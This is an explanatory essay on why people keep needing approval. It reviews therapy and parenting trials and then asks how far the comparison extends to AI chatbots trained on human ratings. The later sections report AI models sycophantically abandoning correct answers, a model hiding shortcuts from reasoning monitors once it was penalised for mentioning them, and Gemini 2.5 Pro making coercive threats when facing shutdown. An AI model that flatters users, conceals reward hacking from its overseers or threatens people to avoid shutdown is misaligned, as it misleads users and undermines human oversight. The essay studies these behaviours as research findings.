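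Knowing that the asking does harm doesn't settle the matter either. People can get the highest score on the reassurance questionnaire only if they agree that others get fed up with their asking, so some of them keep asking even though they know it annoys people. But Daniel may think that not asking is riskier, because he would miss the first signs that his girlfriend was leaving. He would be choosing a poor way to seek safety, while knowing that his questions annoy her.

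Reassurance seeking may also be less harmful to relationships than Coyne thought. On average, it only weakly predicts later rejection, and asking for reassurance sometimes brings couples closer. Researchers haven't yet identified a large group of people who clearly lose more acceptance than they gain by seeking approval, so the hardest test of whether the motive is self-sustaining remains mostly untried.

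The result with the sweets is the hardest to explain as a search for safety, because the woman with the bowl was a stranger who couldn't protect or abandon the students, though some may have expected to see her again on campus. Stronger evidence against that explanation would be a sociotropic person who is sure of her partner and friends but still eats food she doesn't want so that a stranger on a train won't feel greedy. Even then, she might be acting out of kindness rather than a need for approval.

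## Whether dependence on approval can be reduced

Treatment can also help explain why people keep seeking approval, because a therapist can try to change whatever seems to sustain the need and see whether it weakens. Suppose Ruth believes that her colleagues will drop her if she disappoints them. If she stops believing this and then cares less what they think, the belief was sustaining her need for approval. If she cares just as much after losing the belief, her need is closer to what Allport called functional autonomy.

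Neither result would be conclusive. Ruth might agree with her therapist in a session but still expect the worst when a colleague frowns, which would mean the belief hasn't really changed. A self-sustaining motive can also end, since Allport claimed only that such motives no longer depend on their origins.

The change is also difficult to measure. Therapists usually make it clear that they regard dependence on approval as a problem, so a patient who badly wants her therapist's approval has a reason to report that she no longer depends on approval, even if she still does.

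### Testing the belief that one must be liked

Cognitive therapy, which Aaron Beck developed in the 1960s, treats a patient's beliefs as claims she can check. *Cognitive behavioral treatment for depressed adolescents* quotes one such belief from a standard questionnaire: "My value as a person depends greatly on what others think of me". A therapist might ask Ruth to turn a belief like this into a prediction. She says she is 80% sure that a colleague will be cold to her for a week if she refuses to swap shifts, and then she refuses. If the colleague is friendly the next morning, Ruth learns that disapproval is rarer than she thought. If the colleague sulks, she may learn that she can bear disapproval, which is more useful to know.

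The best-known evidence comes from a large American trial of the 1980s, the Treatment of Depression Collaborative Research Program. It compared 16 weeks of cognitive behavioural therapy, interpersonal therapy (which concentrates on relationships), an antidepressant, and a placebo. Imber and colleagues (1990) examined whether each treatment had changed the things its theory predicted it would. They mostly found no such pattern, but cognitive therapy did specifically reduce the need for social approval. One positive result among several comparisons could be due to chance, but it is the result that Beck's theory predicts.

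The need for approval also fell in the trial as a whole. Patients rated 11 statements from 1 to 7, and the average total among the 154 with complete data dropped from 45.8 to 37.0, about 0.7 standard deviations. The average answer moved from slightly above the middle of the scale to slightly below it. Eighteen months after treatment, the average total had barely changed among the 142 patients still in the study (36.7 to 36.3). Patients who were still depressed at the end of treatment tended to need approval more (*r* = .47). Some of the need thus seems to rise and fall with depression, perhaps because rejection seems more likely to people in a low mood.

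The patients' ranking changed less than their average score. Scores before and after treatment correlated at .56, so the patients who needed approval most before treatment tended to need it most afterward. Romens, Abramson and Alloy (2009) found similar stability (.62) over seven years in young people at high or low risk of depression. However, they selected people with extreme scores, which inflates a correlation, and their measure of risk covered many beliefs besides those about approval.

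A more recent trial in Tokyo compared cognitive therapy with sympathetic conversation. *The effect of cognitive behavioral therapy on future thinking* (Amano, Katayama and colleagues, 2023) analysed data from 31 patients with major depression, most of them also taking medication. In the comparison group, therapists encouraged patients to talk about their daily lives and offered empathy, but didn't teach skills or try to solve problems. The table shows the average need-for-approval scores.

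| Treatment | Before | After 16 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive therapy | 28.8 | 19.8 |
| Talking only | 23.2 | 20.1 |

The score fell more with cognitive therapy (*p* = .012). Depression improved about equally in both groups, so the extra fall is hard to attribute to better mood. But the cognitive therapy group started 5.6 points higher and finished level with the other group, so much of its extra fall may reflect the usual tendency of high scores to move towards the average. (Amano and colleagues report an average fall of 8.0 points for this group, but their own averages give 9.0.) Patients in either group might have answered to please their therapist, but only those in cognitive therapy had spent weeks learning which beliefs their therapist considered unhelpful.

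### Practising being disapproved of

In exposure therapy, patients do what they fear until they learn that it is safe. The American psychologist Albert Ellis used "shame-attacking exercises", such as calling out the names of the stops on a crowded bus. Therapists who treat social anxiety set similar tasks to break the avoidance that can keep a fear of disapproval going.

In an exercise like this, Ruth may find that the other passengers hardly look up, and learn that people disapprove less often than she feared. That alone may make her calmer, because she now believes she has their approval, but she may still need it as much as before. The exercise can also weaken the need itself, but only if she meets some real disapproval and finds that her life is no worse for it.

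Therapies that include exposure reduce anxiety. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues (2014) combined 101 trials of treatments for social anxiety disorder and estimated that individual cognitive behavioural therapy reduced symptoms by 1.19 standard deviations more than a waiting list and 0.56 more than a psychological placebo. But a person can become less socially anxious and still want approval as much as before.

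The gains may also not carry over to every setting. If extinction adds new learning without erasing the old, Ruth might stop minding frowns from strangers on a bus but still dread one from her manager. This is a reason to practise with many different people.

Exposure therapy could also provide the example that Allport's paper lacks: a patient who comes to expect no harm from disapproval but minds it as much as ever. Before each exercise, therapists could ask patients how much harm they expect from disapproval and, separately, how much they would mind it. Both ratings would probably decline together in most patients.

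### Going back to the original evenings

Jeffrey Young developed schema therapy partly for patients who accept the argument against a belief but don't feel any different. He used "schema" to mean a broad pattern of memories, feelings and beliefs that usually forms in childhood. One schema he listed is approval-seeking, in which a person's sense of worth depends mainly on how others react. Young traced it to families that accept children only on conditions, an explanation that closely resembles the one in self-determination theory.

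A schema therapist might ask Ruth to close her eyes and picture an evening when she was nine and had brought home a bad mark. Ruth then imagines an adult coming into the room, telling her father that a child needs affection whatever her marks, and comforting her. The exercise is meant to change how the memory feels, since Ruth already knows that her father was wrong. The therapist also tries, within professional limits, to give Ruth some of the acceptance she missed as a child.

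In a Dutch trial of 323 patients, Bamelis and colleagues (2014) found that more people recovered from personality disorders, including dependent personality disorder, after schema therapy than after the usual treatment. Recovery meant no longer qualifying for the diagnosis, and patients could reach that point while still needing approval as much as before. An accepting therapist may also become a new source of approval. A patient could then feel secure during treatment and lose that security when it ends, so trials of schema therapy need to test patients well after their last session.

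Insight into the past may be useful in ordinary cognitive therapy too. Hayes, Castonguay and Goldfried (1996) found that patients stayed well longer over the next 24 months when their therapists gave more attention to their earlier development. But the study didn't randomly assign therapists to do this, and patients who were already doing well may have been more willing to discuss their childhoods. If insight did cause the improvement, that would be some evidence that the need for approval is unlike Leonard's phobia, which persisted after he discovered its origin.

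### Making a bad verdict cost less

Self-compassion training, developed mainly by the psychologist Kristin Neff, teaches people to treat themselves after a failure as they would treat a friend, to remember that everybody fails, and to notice painful feelings without dwelling on them. It does not address whether others disapprove. In the earlier equation for self-esteem, *E* = *b* + *ka*, the training is meant to lower *k*, the effect of acceptance and rejection, and not just to raise *b*, the usual level.

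Neff and Roos Vonk (2009) found that more self-compassionate people had steadier self-worth that depended less on outcomes such as others' approval. This was a correlation, and people who don't need approval may find it easier to be kind to themselves. In a small trial, Neff and Christopher Germer (2013) found that people who took an eight-week course gained more self-compassion than people on a waiting list, and their gains lasted a year. To show that the course reduces dependence on approval, researchers would also have to test how people react when somebody dislikes them.

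The most direct experiment on making self-worth less conditional is reported in *Unconditional Regard Buffers Children's Negative Self-Feelings* (Brummelman, Thomaes, Walton and colleagues, 2014), which analysed 247 Dutch pupils aged 11 to 15. The pupils spent about 15 minutes writing about a time when they had made a mistake or done something stupid. One group described a classmate or friend who had valued them just as much afterwards, a second described someone who had valued them less, and a third described someone who hardly knew them. Three weeks later, on the evening they received their report cards, the pupils rated how ashamed, insecure, weak, powerless and out of control they felt, from 1 to 4.

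Low grades hurt less among pupils who had recalled unconditional acceptance. In that group, a pupil with grades one standard deviation below the class average would be expected to score only 0.20 points higher on bad feelings than a pupil with grades one standard deviation above it. The expected gap was about 0.66 points among pupils who had recalled conditional acceptance and 0.62 among those who had written about a near-stranger. For pupils with low grades, recalling unconditional acceptance reduced bad feelings by 0.27 points, or roughly 0.4 standard deviations.

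The exercise didn't change the average pupil's feelings or anyone's later grades, so caring less about a bad mark didn't seem to harm pupils' work. Recalling conditional acceptance also had no effect, compared with writing about someone they barely knew. The evidence for the main comparisons was only moderately strong (*p* = .02 and .03), and the trial's ISRCTN registry entry, *Can briefly reflecting upon unconditional regard buffer adolescents negative self-feelings*, doesn't list it as registered in advance. The researchers didn't measure the pupils' feelings beforehand or after that one evening.

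Brummelman and colleagues suggest that the pupils no longer expected others to judge them for low grades. If so, the pupils may have wanted acceptance as much as before but felt surer of having it. In the equation, a low grade would have had less effect on *a*, how accepted they felt, while *k* stayed the same. This fits the idea that a belief about other people was sustaining the distress, but it does not show that anyone had stopped needing approval.

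The approach can also backfire. In two experiments in Thomaes, Sedikides and colleagues' *Emotional contrast or compensation*, preadolescents thought about people who supported them either just before or just after other children disapproved of them. Among children who already had trouble with their peers, the reminder strengthened outward reactions to the disapproval and slowed recovery from inward distress. The reminder may have made the rejection feel worse by contrast. This exercise may therefore be least helpful to the children who most need reassurance, although the disapproval here came within minutes, not after three weeks as the grades did.

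### Changing the parents

If conditional regard maintains a child's need for approval, teaching parents to drop the conditions should reduce that need. Such programmes work only if the parents behave differently and the children then change as a result.

The How-to Parenting Program, based on a book by Adele Faber and Elaine Mazlish, teaches parents to combine affection and clear rules with autonomy support. In an early study reported by Medical Xpress (2013), children noticed no difference in their relationship with their parents just after the course, but felt better about themselves and had fewer emotional and behavioural problems. The study had no control group, so the children might have improved anyway.

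The same team then randomly assigned 293 parents to the seven-week course or a waiting list. *How-to parenting program* (Mageau, Joussemet and colleagues, 2022) assessed the parents' behaviour, and *Evaluating the Impact of the How‐to Parenting Program on Child Mental Health* (2025) assessed the children's emotional and behavioural problems. Neither outcome is strong evidence about the need for approval. For example, a boy may hit his sister less and still feel that he has to earn his father's love.

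The Parent Check-In is much shorter, at two sessions. In *Effectiveness of a brief preventive parenting intervention*, Grolnick, Levitt and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 57 parents of children aged 8 to 12 to the sessions or a waiting list. Afterwards, both parents and children reported less controlling behaviour by the parents. The children also reported more autonomy support from their parents and fewer behaviour problems of their own. The children's reports are useful because parents who have just been taught to be less controlling know which answers are expected. The effects were modest, and some measures showed no significant change. Grolnick and colleagues had also hoped that the children would act for more autonomous reasons, but the improvement they highlight in children is in behaviour.

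An earlier study, published by John Mark Froiland in 2011, examined children's motivation more directly. Froiland taught the parents of 15 children to support their children's autonomy during homework. Compared with another group, these parents said their children had become more willing learners, and the children reported better moods during homework. However, the parents, rather than the children, rated the children's motivation. In *Encouraging autonomy support in early adolescence*, 16 parents completed questionnaires before and after a six-week online course. They liked the course but showed no significant change in autonomy support.

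Even a good programme would probably reduce the need for approval only slightly. If a course reduced parents' conditional regard by 0.3 standard deviations, and the whole correlation of .29 between conditional regard and contingent self-worth were causal, children's contingent self-worth would fall by 0.3 × 0.29, or about 0.09 standard deviations. A trial would need roughly 2,000 children in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. The Parent Check-In trial, with 57 families, could reliably detect only differences of about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more. A null result for children in a trial of this size would therefore be very weak evidence against a small effect.

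Waiting-list trials also can't separate the effect of autonomy support from the effects of attention and encouragement. A trial led by Mireille Joussemet, listed in Decentrialz's *Improving Preschoolers' Mental Health*, is designed to compare the How-to programme with a different parenting course in 320 participants.

These programmes test whether a child's need for approval depends on how their parents behave now. Ruth's father is now kind to her whatever she does, but a mark of 85 still bothers her. If children's need for approval eases when their parents change, it may be easier to reverse while a child still lives at home than after twenty years of avoiding disapproval.

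### Whether people would become less considerate

Someone who cared nothing for other people's opinions might fail to notice that she had hurt them. Beck's description of sociality, reproduced by the Beck Institute (2021), lists approval with intimacy, sharing, empathy and understanding as things that sociable people find rewarding. Therapy that reduced the desire for approval might also reduce the desire for the others. *Link of dysfunctional attitudes with the negative self-model* reports that dependent and perfectionist beliefs both go with a poor view of oneself, but that people with dependent beliefs tend to see others as reliable and supportive, while those with perfectionist beliefs about achievement and self-control tend to see others as unreliable and rejecting. In Crocker's first-year study, students who based their self-worth on approval were less aggressive.

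Therapists can answer that they want to reduce dependence on approval without reducing concern for others. Suppose a patient at the hospital complains that Ruth was brusque. If Ruth is concerned about the patient, she asks what happened and apologises. If she depends on approval, she may spend the weekend wondering whether she is a bad person, or avoid the patient, and neither helps the patient. In 1995 Stephanie Rude and Barbara Burnham found that questionnaires on dependency mix neediness, an anxious worry about rejection, with connectedness, which includes valuing relationships and noticing how one's actions affect people. Only neediness was associated with depression.

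The distinction is sound, but treatment trials seldom check that patients keep their regard for others while losing their need for approval. In the American depression trial, "What other people think of me is important" was one of the two statements most closely tied to the need-for-approval score. Ruth could lower her score on that statement by learning to live with criticism or by no longer listening to it. Her colleagues and patients could judge which had happened better than she could, so researchers could ask them, before and after treatment, how considerate she is.

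## How far the comparison with AI models trained on approval holds

Companies that build AI chatbots also make approval conditional. They train their models partly on people's judgments of the answers, so that the models produce more of what people like. Many of these models agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy, which researchers call sycophancy. A chatbot that drops a correct answer as soon as a user objects looks a little like someone who can't bear disapproval. Whether the likeness goes deeper depends on whether the training causes the sycophancy and on what the training changes in the model.

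### From ratings to weights

A language model is a program that produces text one word or part of a word at a time. Its output depends on the prompt and on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train a base model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. They then train it to imitate example answers to questions and requests, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Feedback training usually comes next, and adjusts the weights so that the model produces outputs that raters score highly.

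1. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one.
2. Developers train a second program, the reward model, to give each answer a score, so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer raters will choose.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty stops the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

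Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the weights directly from the raters' choices. Others replace the human raters with an AI judge that follows written criteria.

### How a small preference grows

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can turn a slight preference for agreement into a strong habit. Suppose a user writes that antibiotics cure colds, and 55% of the time raters choose an answer that agrees with her over one that corrects her. In the usual statistical model, the agreeing answer's score is then higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

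In idealised training, the odds that the model agrees change as follows:

odds after training = odds before training × (0.55/0.45)^*β*

*β* measures how strongly the training favours high scores over staying near the starting point. If the model agreed 20% of the time at first, its odds of agreeing were 0.25, and the formula gives these results.

| Training strength (*β*) | Chance that the model agrees |
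|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 93% |

If only 45% of raters had preferred the agreeing answer, the same training at a strength of 10 would have cut agreement to about 3%. The process magnifies whichever preference the raters have, but it can't make an answer more common if the model never gives it, because it multiplies the answer's existing probability, which is zero.

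Developers can also leave the weights unchanged, have the model write several answers, and show the user the one with the highest score. In this example, an agreeing answer always scores higher than a disagreeing one, so the user sees an agreeing answer whenever the model writes at least one. With 16 answers, that happens 97% of the time.

To see how often real reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the endorsing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger sets made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest. A model was also more sycophantic overall after feedback training than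 before it.

The formula assumes unlimited data and perfect training, and the experiment measured the reward models' scores, not the raters' preferences. A rater may also choose the agreeing answer without liking flattery. Shapira and colleagues point out that raters may share the user's mistake. For example, someone who believes that antibiotics cure colds will choose the agreeing answer because it seems true.

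### What models do before preference training

If raters' preferences were the main source of sycophancy, models should show little of it before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three small models whose developers had published versions from each stage of training. The table shows each model's sycophancy score after supervised fine-tuning and then after preference training.

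| Behaviour | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer when the user argues | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Agreeing with the user's stated opinion | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Protecting the user's self-image when giving advice | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In every case, the model had at least 92% of its later score before preference training. That figure somewhat understates the effect of preference training on opinions, where agreeing half the time would be neutral. Before preference training, Tülu 3 had about 83% of its final margin above 50%.

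OLMo 3's largest increase on opinions, 11.7 points, came in its final training stage, where the reward depends on whether a program finds the answer correct, not on anyone's approval.

Yang and colleagues also looked for a pattern of internal activity that accompanies agreement with the user, and measured how strongly the training examples evoked it. Fine-tuning examples evoked it about as strongly as preference examples did, and the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. But in all three models, preferred answers evoked the pattern more strongly than rejected ones, as the account of amplification would predict.

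The main weakness of this evidence is that AI models wrote many of the fine-tuning examples, and those models had already been through preference training. A new model may therefore have picked up earlier raters' preferences by imitating those examples. Larger models may also behave differently.

### Two kinds of giving way

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) explain much of the disagreement by separating two behaviours. They tested 13 model versions from five families on multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability each version gave to each option.

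The first behaviour is deference to a claim that appears with the question, such as "I think the answer is B". Every base model showed it, and gave more weight to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger who was usually wrong. Much of the effect came from merely naming an option, since the sentence "One of the listed options is B" had at least half as much effect as the professor's statement.

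The second behaviour is giving up an answer after the user replies, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The three base models that Yao and colleagues could test mostly kept their answers. Every version with further training gave up correct answers more often than its base model. The released models gave up more than half of the answers they held loosely, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. The behaviour was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3, but in OLMo 2 it grew at each stage.

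The number of answers a model changes can be a poor measure of how far a user's claim moves it. Suppose a base model favours the right answer by 1 unit and a released model favours it by 6. If a user's claim shifts both by 2 units towards a wrong answer, only the base model changes its answer. Yao and colleagues found that later training generally made models favour their first answers more strongly, so a released model could change its answer less often than its base model even if the user's claim moves it just as far.

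### What raters and AI judges reward

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) counted agreement as inappropriate only when the user's claim called for correction or qualification, since a user who is right should be told so. They first examined three collections of human ratings. The preferred answer was more often the more agreeable of the two than the less agreeable, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points.

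These gaps look small partly because the two answers were often equally agreeable. When they differed, raters preferred the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in the third. By the formula above, a 59% preference would raise agreement from 20% to about 90% at a training strength of 10. But this overstates the danger, because raters often favoured agreement most when the user was right, and may have preferred those answers for other qualities too.

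Raters' preferences also differed between collections when users were wrong. On invalid claims about morality or relationships, visitors to a public website that compares chatbots favoured agreeable answers by 23.4 points. In a collection designed to capture diverse values from five countries, raters slightly favoured less agreeable answers, by 2.3 points. So whether raters prefer agreement depends on who they are and what developers ask them to judge.

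AI judges can add a preference that no human rater expressed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write marking criteria for 20 values, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views", and those for social harmony rewarded avoiding corrections even when the user was wrong. The researchers then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, to either emphasise or suppress each value. After 1,000 training steps, the copies that emphasised a value agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those that suppressed it. The gap was 0.3 percentage points at step 10 and grew throughout training. But the researchers chose these values because they were likely to produce this effect, and 20 random values gave mixed results.

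A prompt can increase agreement without further training. When the same researchers put a short profile of the user before the user's message, inappropriate agreement rose by 7.0 points on average across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference.

### Why agreement doesn't show a wish for approval

In ordinary English, a sycophant flatters people to gain something from them. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object that tests of AI models measure only whether answers match the user's view. They found that none of the tests they reviewed asked people whether the answers seemed sycophantic, and suggest "agreeableness bias" as a more accurate name.

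At least four processes could make a model accept a user's claim that antibiotics cure colds. It may treat the claim as evidence. It may continue the conversation as people in its training text often do. It may have learned to agree whenever a user sounds sure. Or it may select the answer because it predicts that agreeing will please the user. Only the last process has approval as a goal, and even then approval could be a means to something else. Base models have had no feedback training, so their deference must come from another process.

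In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner (2022) argues that training an AI on rewards doesn't normally make reward its goal. Turner imagines an AI rewarded, by the press of a button, for putting away trash. Each reward strengthens whatever processing came just before it, such as a rule to grab trash that appears in the centre of view. Even if the AI later works out that the button changes its processing, it has no reason to seize the button, because training has strengthened its thoughts about trash, not thoughts about being strengthened.

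Training on approval could strengthen a rule such as "agree when the user objects" in a model that never represents whether anyone is pleased. Behaviourists similarly defined a reinforcer by its effect on behaviour, whether or not the animal wanted it.

Critics reply that Turner's argument covers only some kinds of learning. Models trained on rewards sometimes exploit flaws in the scoring, for instance by passing a test without doing the task. Such a model could be pursuing the score itself, or it could be repeating a routine that happened to exploit a flaw during training. The two explanations predict different behavior only in new situations, where a routine would repeat what used to score well and a model that pursued reward would look for whatever scores well now.

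### The four tests applied to a model

The first test of a self-sustaining motive is whether it persists after the rewards for it stop. A released model passes automatically because its developers usually stop changing its weights. Its answers no longer earn rewards, and nothing in a conversation can make it less inclined to agree in the next one. The fixed weights are enough to explain why it keeps agreeing. Ruth's brain has kept learning through all the years in which her father was kind to her whatever she did, so we still need to explain why her need for approval has persisted.

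Even continued training without approval might not weaken the habit. In the algorithm that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used, an answer's effect on the weights depends on how far its score is above or below the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. If approval stopped and every answer scored 0, the average would also be 0, and the scores would not change the weights. A pigeon, by contrast, does learn something when food stops following a light. To reduce agreement, developers have to score it below the alternatives.

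Another test is whether the behaviour weakens when nobody is watching. A model's prompt nearly always implies a reader, but researchers can change who the reader seems to be. The experiment with profiles approximates this test, because agreement rose when the model had a description of the user and hardly changed when the description fitted someone else. This shows that models adjust to their audience, but training on approval may not be the cause, since people in the training text adjust to their audiences too.

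Sycophancy that continued even when it lost approval would be stronger evidence for the comparison. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?* (Hryszko, 2026) recounts how OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 that flattered users excessively. The flattery was losing approval by then, but the model couldn't learn this from the reaction.

Models respond to what a particular user seems to want. Without profiles, the 14 models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages whose writers seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of those whose writers seemed open to it. A person who wanted approval would show the same pattern, but so would a person who was being polite. The 14.0% rate is harder to explain as a search for approval, because those users had signalled that they would accept a correction.

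The last test, whether a motive survives knowledge of its origins, is hardest to apply to a model. A chatbot can describe sycophancy, explain how feedback training might produce it, and then agree with the next mistaken user. Ruth's account of her childhood may be wrong, but it draws on her own memories. The chatbot may be repeating articles from its training text, and its explanation doesn't show that the information affects its other answers.

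### What a child has that a model lacks

Several explanations of why people need approval start from needs that have no obvious counterpart in a language model. People may have an inborn concern for acceptance, and children depend on particular adults for food, comfort and protection. A language model doesn't risk losing any of these when a rater prefers another answer, and it has no bond with the rater.

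Reward also works differently. A father's smile affects Ruth because she sees it and enjoys it, and she may remember it for years. Feedback training uses a score to calculate changes to the model's weights after the answer is complete. The model needn't read the score, and the calculation is the same whether or not the model has experiences. A child may fear losing a father's love, but the score usually comes from a reward model, which only predicts what people would prefer and has no affection to withdraw.

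The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has a theory about the difference in reward. Byrnes (2025), *Social drives 2*, proposes that the human brain has a built-in "Approval Reward" that makes people feel good when someone they like or admire seems pleased with them, and bad when that person seems displeased. Imagining the other person's reaction produces a weaker version of the same reward. Byrnes guesses that people give themselves this reward thousands of times a day, often without noticing, and that it accounts for much of what they call pride.

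This version of the inborn view could cover both descriptions of Ruth. When she studies alone, she may briefly imagine how she would look to a tutor and get the small reward at once. A standard she seems to hold privately would still depend on an imagined audience. The theory is speculative. Byrnes places the mechanism in groups of brain cells that nobody has yet identified, and one reader objected that a theory that also explains why people save up for a car can explain too much.

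*6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that ordinary rewards wouldn't give an AI the same motive. If someone secretly pressed a reward button whenever she noticed a robot following rules, Byrnes expects the robot would acquire a "desire to be noticed following the rules", but no pride in following them. The human reward responds to a person's thoughts, including those nobody else can observe, whereas the button responds only to visible behaviour.

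On Turner's argument, the robot might not acquire even that desire. If someone is always watching during training, the reward strengthens rule-following without teaching the robot to distinguish being seen from being unseen. Byrnes's prediction becomes more likely if the robot often breaks rules unobserved without losing any reward. Turner and Byrnes may therefore disagree more about what experience the robot will have than about how reward works.

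Byrnes treats language models separately because they learn mainly by imitating people. He thinks their training on human writing leads them to show some of the behaviour that Approval Reward produces in humans. Some researchers find this reassuring, because people who care what others think usually cooperate. More pessimistic researchers reply that the imitation is shallow and will break down as models become more capable. Byrnes doesn't take a side, because he doesn't expect language models to develop into AI with general human-level abilities.

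For AI that learns mainly from rewards, he expects no Approval Reward unless programmers deliberately build one, which nobody yet knows how to do. His later *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* still describes writing a reward that would produce good social motives as an unsolved problem. On this account, training an AI on approval would not by default give it a need for approval.

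### Likenesses that survive

The closest parallel may be compliance without endorsement. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I think the answer is X", where X was wrong, the models with further training switched to X on 61–100% of questions. When the same sentence came before the question, they chose X on only 12–52%. Several models switched from their most confident answers almost as readily as from others. Yao and colleagues call this compliance because switching regardless of confidence doesn't look like a response to evidence.

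A pupil who says whatever will satisfy the teacher is also complying without being persuaded. But introjection involves guilt or shame as well, and the probabilities of four options can't reveal anything like that. It also doesn't mean much if the model returns to the right answer in a fresh conversation. A pupil who takes back his answer after class shows he never accepted the teacher's view, but the model starts again from the same weights and usually has no record of the earlier exchange.

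Training can also teach a model to stop showing what its trainers penalise. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the drop in discussion didn't mean an equal drop in shortcuts.

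This resembles the finding that Israeli pupils suppressed anger more when their mothers' affection depended on it, but also had more trouble controlling it. In both cases, pressure to change what an observer could see left some of the underlying problem in place. The mechanisms may be quite different. A boy who hides his anger usually knows that he is angry and remembers how his mother reacted. A model doesn't need to intend to conceal anything, because reasoning that doesn't mention a shortcut scores better and so becomes more common.

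Giving reasons might help in both cases too. Autonomy-supportive parents explain why they ask for something, while a rater's choice between two answers shows only which was better. If the user was right and the preferred answer agreed with her, the training could strengthen a habit of agreeing with true claims or just of agreeing with users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that ratings can reward agreement for the right reason and still teach the broader habit. An explanation such as "this answer is better because the user's claim is true" would rule out the broader reading, if the training method could use it.

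Reasons would help a model by giving it clearer information. Self-determination theorists think reasons help children partly because children need to feel that they act by choice, and nobody has shown that a model has such a need. Written reasons can also make things worse, as the criteria for supportiveness did.

Hryszko draws a fuller parallel with child development. Some infants, whose caregiver both comforts and frightens them, switch between approaching the caregiver and guarding themselves, a pattern called disorganised attachment. Hryszko argues that developers similarly train models to please users but also to suspect them of disguised attacks. Sycophancy would then be appeasement, and a model that believed it was about to be shut down might turn to threats instead. He claims only that models have a "functional analog" of attachment, not the biological system.

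He tested the idea in 3,000 trials on four models, changing how the instructions described the model's relationship with people but not its goals or rules. In Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only model that made threats often enough for a useful comparison, coercive answers fell from 41.5% to 19.0%. The drop was about 22 points when the model could write out its reasoning first and 7 points when it couldn't.

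The result shows that a description of a relationship can change a model's behaviour. It is much weaker evidence for the developmental explanation, because Hryszko didn't vary how the models had been trained, and the outcome was coercion rather than sycophancy. A model that had merely learned from fiction how trusted and distrusted characters behave might respond the same way.

### Predictions that researchers could test

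Researchers can make two copies of a model and train them differently, which they can't do with a child. The experiments below would help show whether training has made approval a goal for the model or left it with a routine of agreeing.

| Experiment | If approval is a goal | If agreement is a routine |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier ratings show that this user likes answers with some pointless feature, such as naming a colour | The feature appears at once, without further training | The model goes on agreeing and ignores the feature |
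| The prompt says that a program will file the answer and nobody will read it | Agreement falls | Agreement stays about the same |
| Researchers suppress internal activity that represents somebody being pleased | Agreement falls on many topics | Agreement changes little |

The feature in the first experiment should be pointless, so that a model has no other reason to supply it. A model might correct a user who likes corrections, for example, simply to be accurate. A model could still supply a pointless feature because it treats the ratings as instructions. Researchers would therefore need to make the feature conflict with an explicit instruction and see whether approval outweighs that instruction.

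The third experiment builds on work by Yang and colleagues, who artificially strengthened the internal pattern that accompanies agreement. This raised the average sycophancy of SmolLM3's answers from 23.0 to 49.5 on a 100-point scale and Tülu 3's from 21.5 to 41.8, but hardly changed OLMo 3's. However, they derived the pattern from answers that agreed with the user, so it may represent agreement rather than approval. Researchers could instead look for activity that represents one character being pleased with another in stories where no one agrees with anyone. If suppressing that activity made a model less sycophantic towards its users, that would be the first good evidence that approval itself contributes to sycophancy.

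To find out what causes the sycophancy, researchers could fine-tune a base model only on answers written by people, so that no earlier model's training influenced it. One copy would then learn from raters who favoured agreement, a second from raters who favoured accuracy, and a third from random choices. If all three ended up about equally sycophantic, the raters' preferences would matter little. If the first were more sycophantic than the others, researchers could keep training all three on tasks with checkable answers and see how long the difference lasted.

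Shapira and colleagues suggest varying who rates the answers. They expect more sycophancy when the rater also wrote the prompt, because the writer is more likely to share a mistake in it. Hryszko predicts that a model's internal activity will differ between hostile and harmless users, and that this difference will correlate with whether the model complies or resists. That alone wouldn't establish a likeness to attachment, since any model that refuses dangerous requests needs some way to recognise them. A stronger test would be whether the difference appears only in models trained both to please users and to suspect them, and whether models trained to do just one are less sycophantic.
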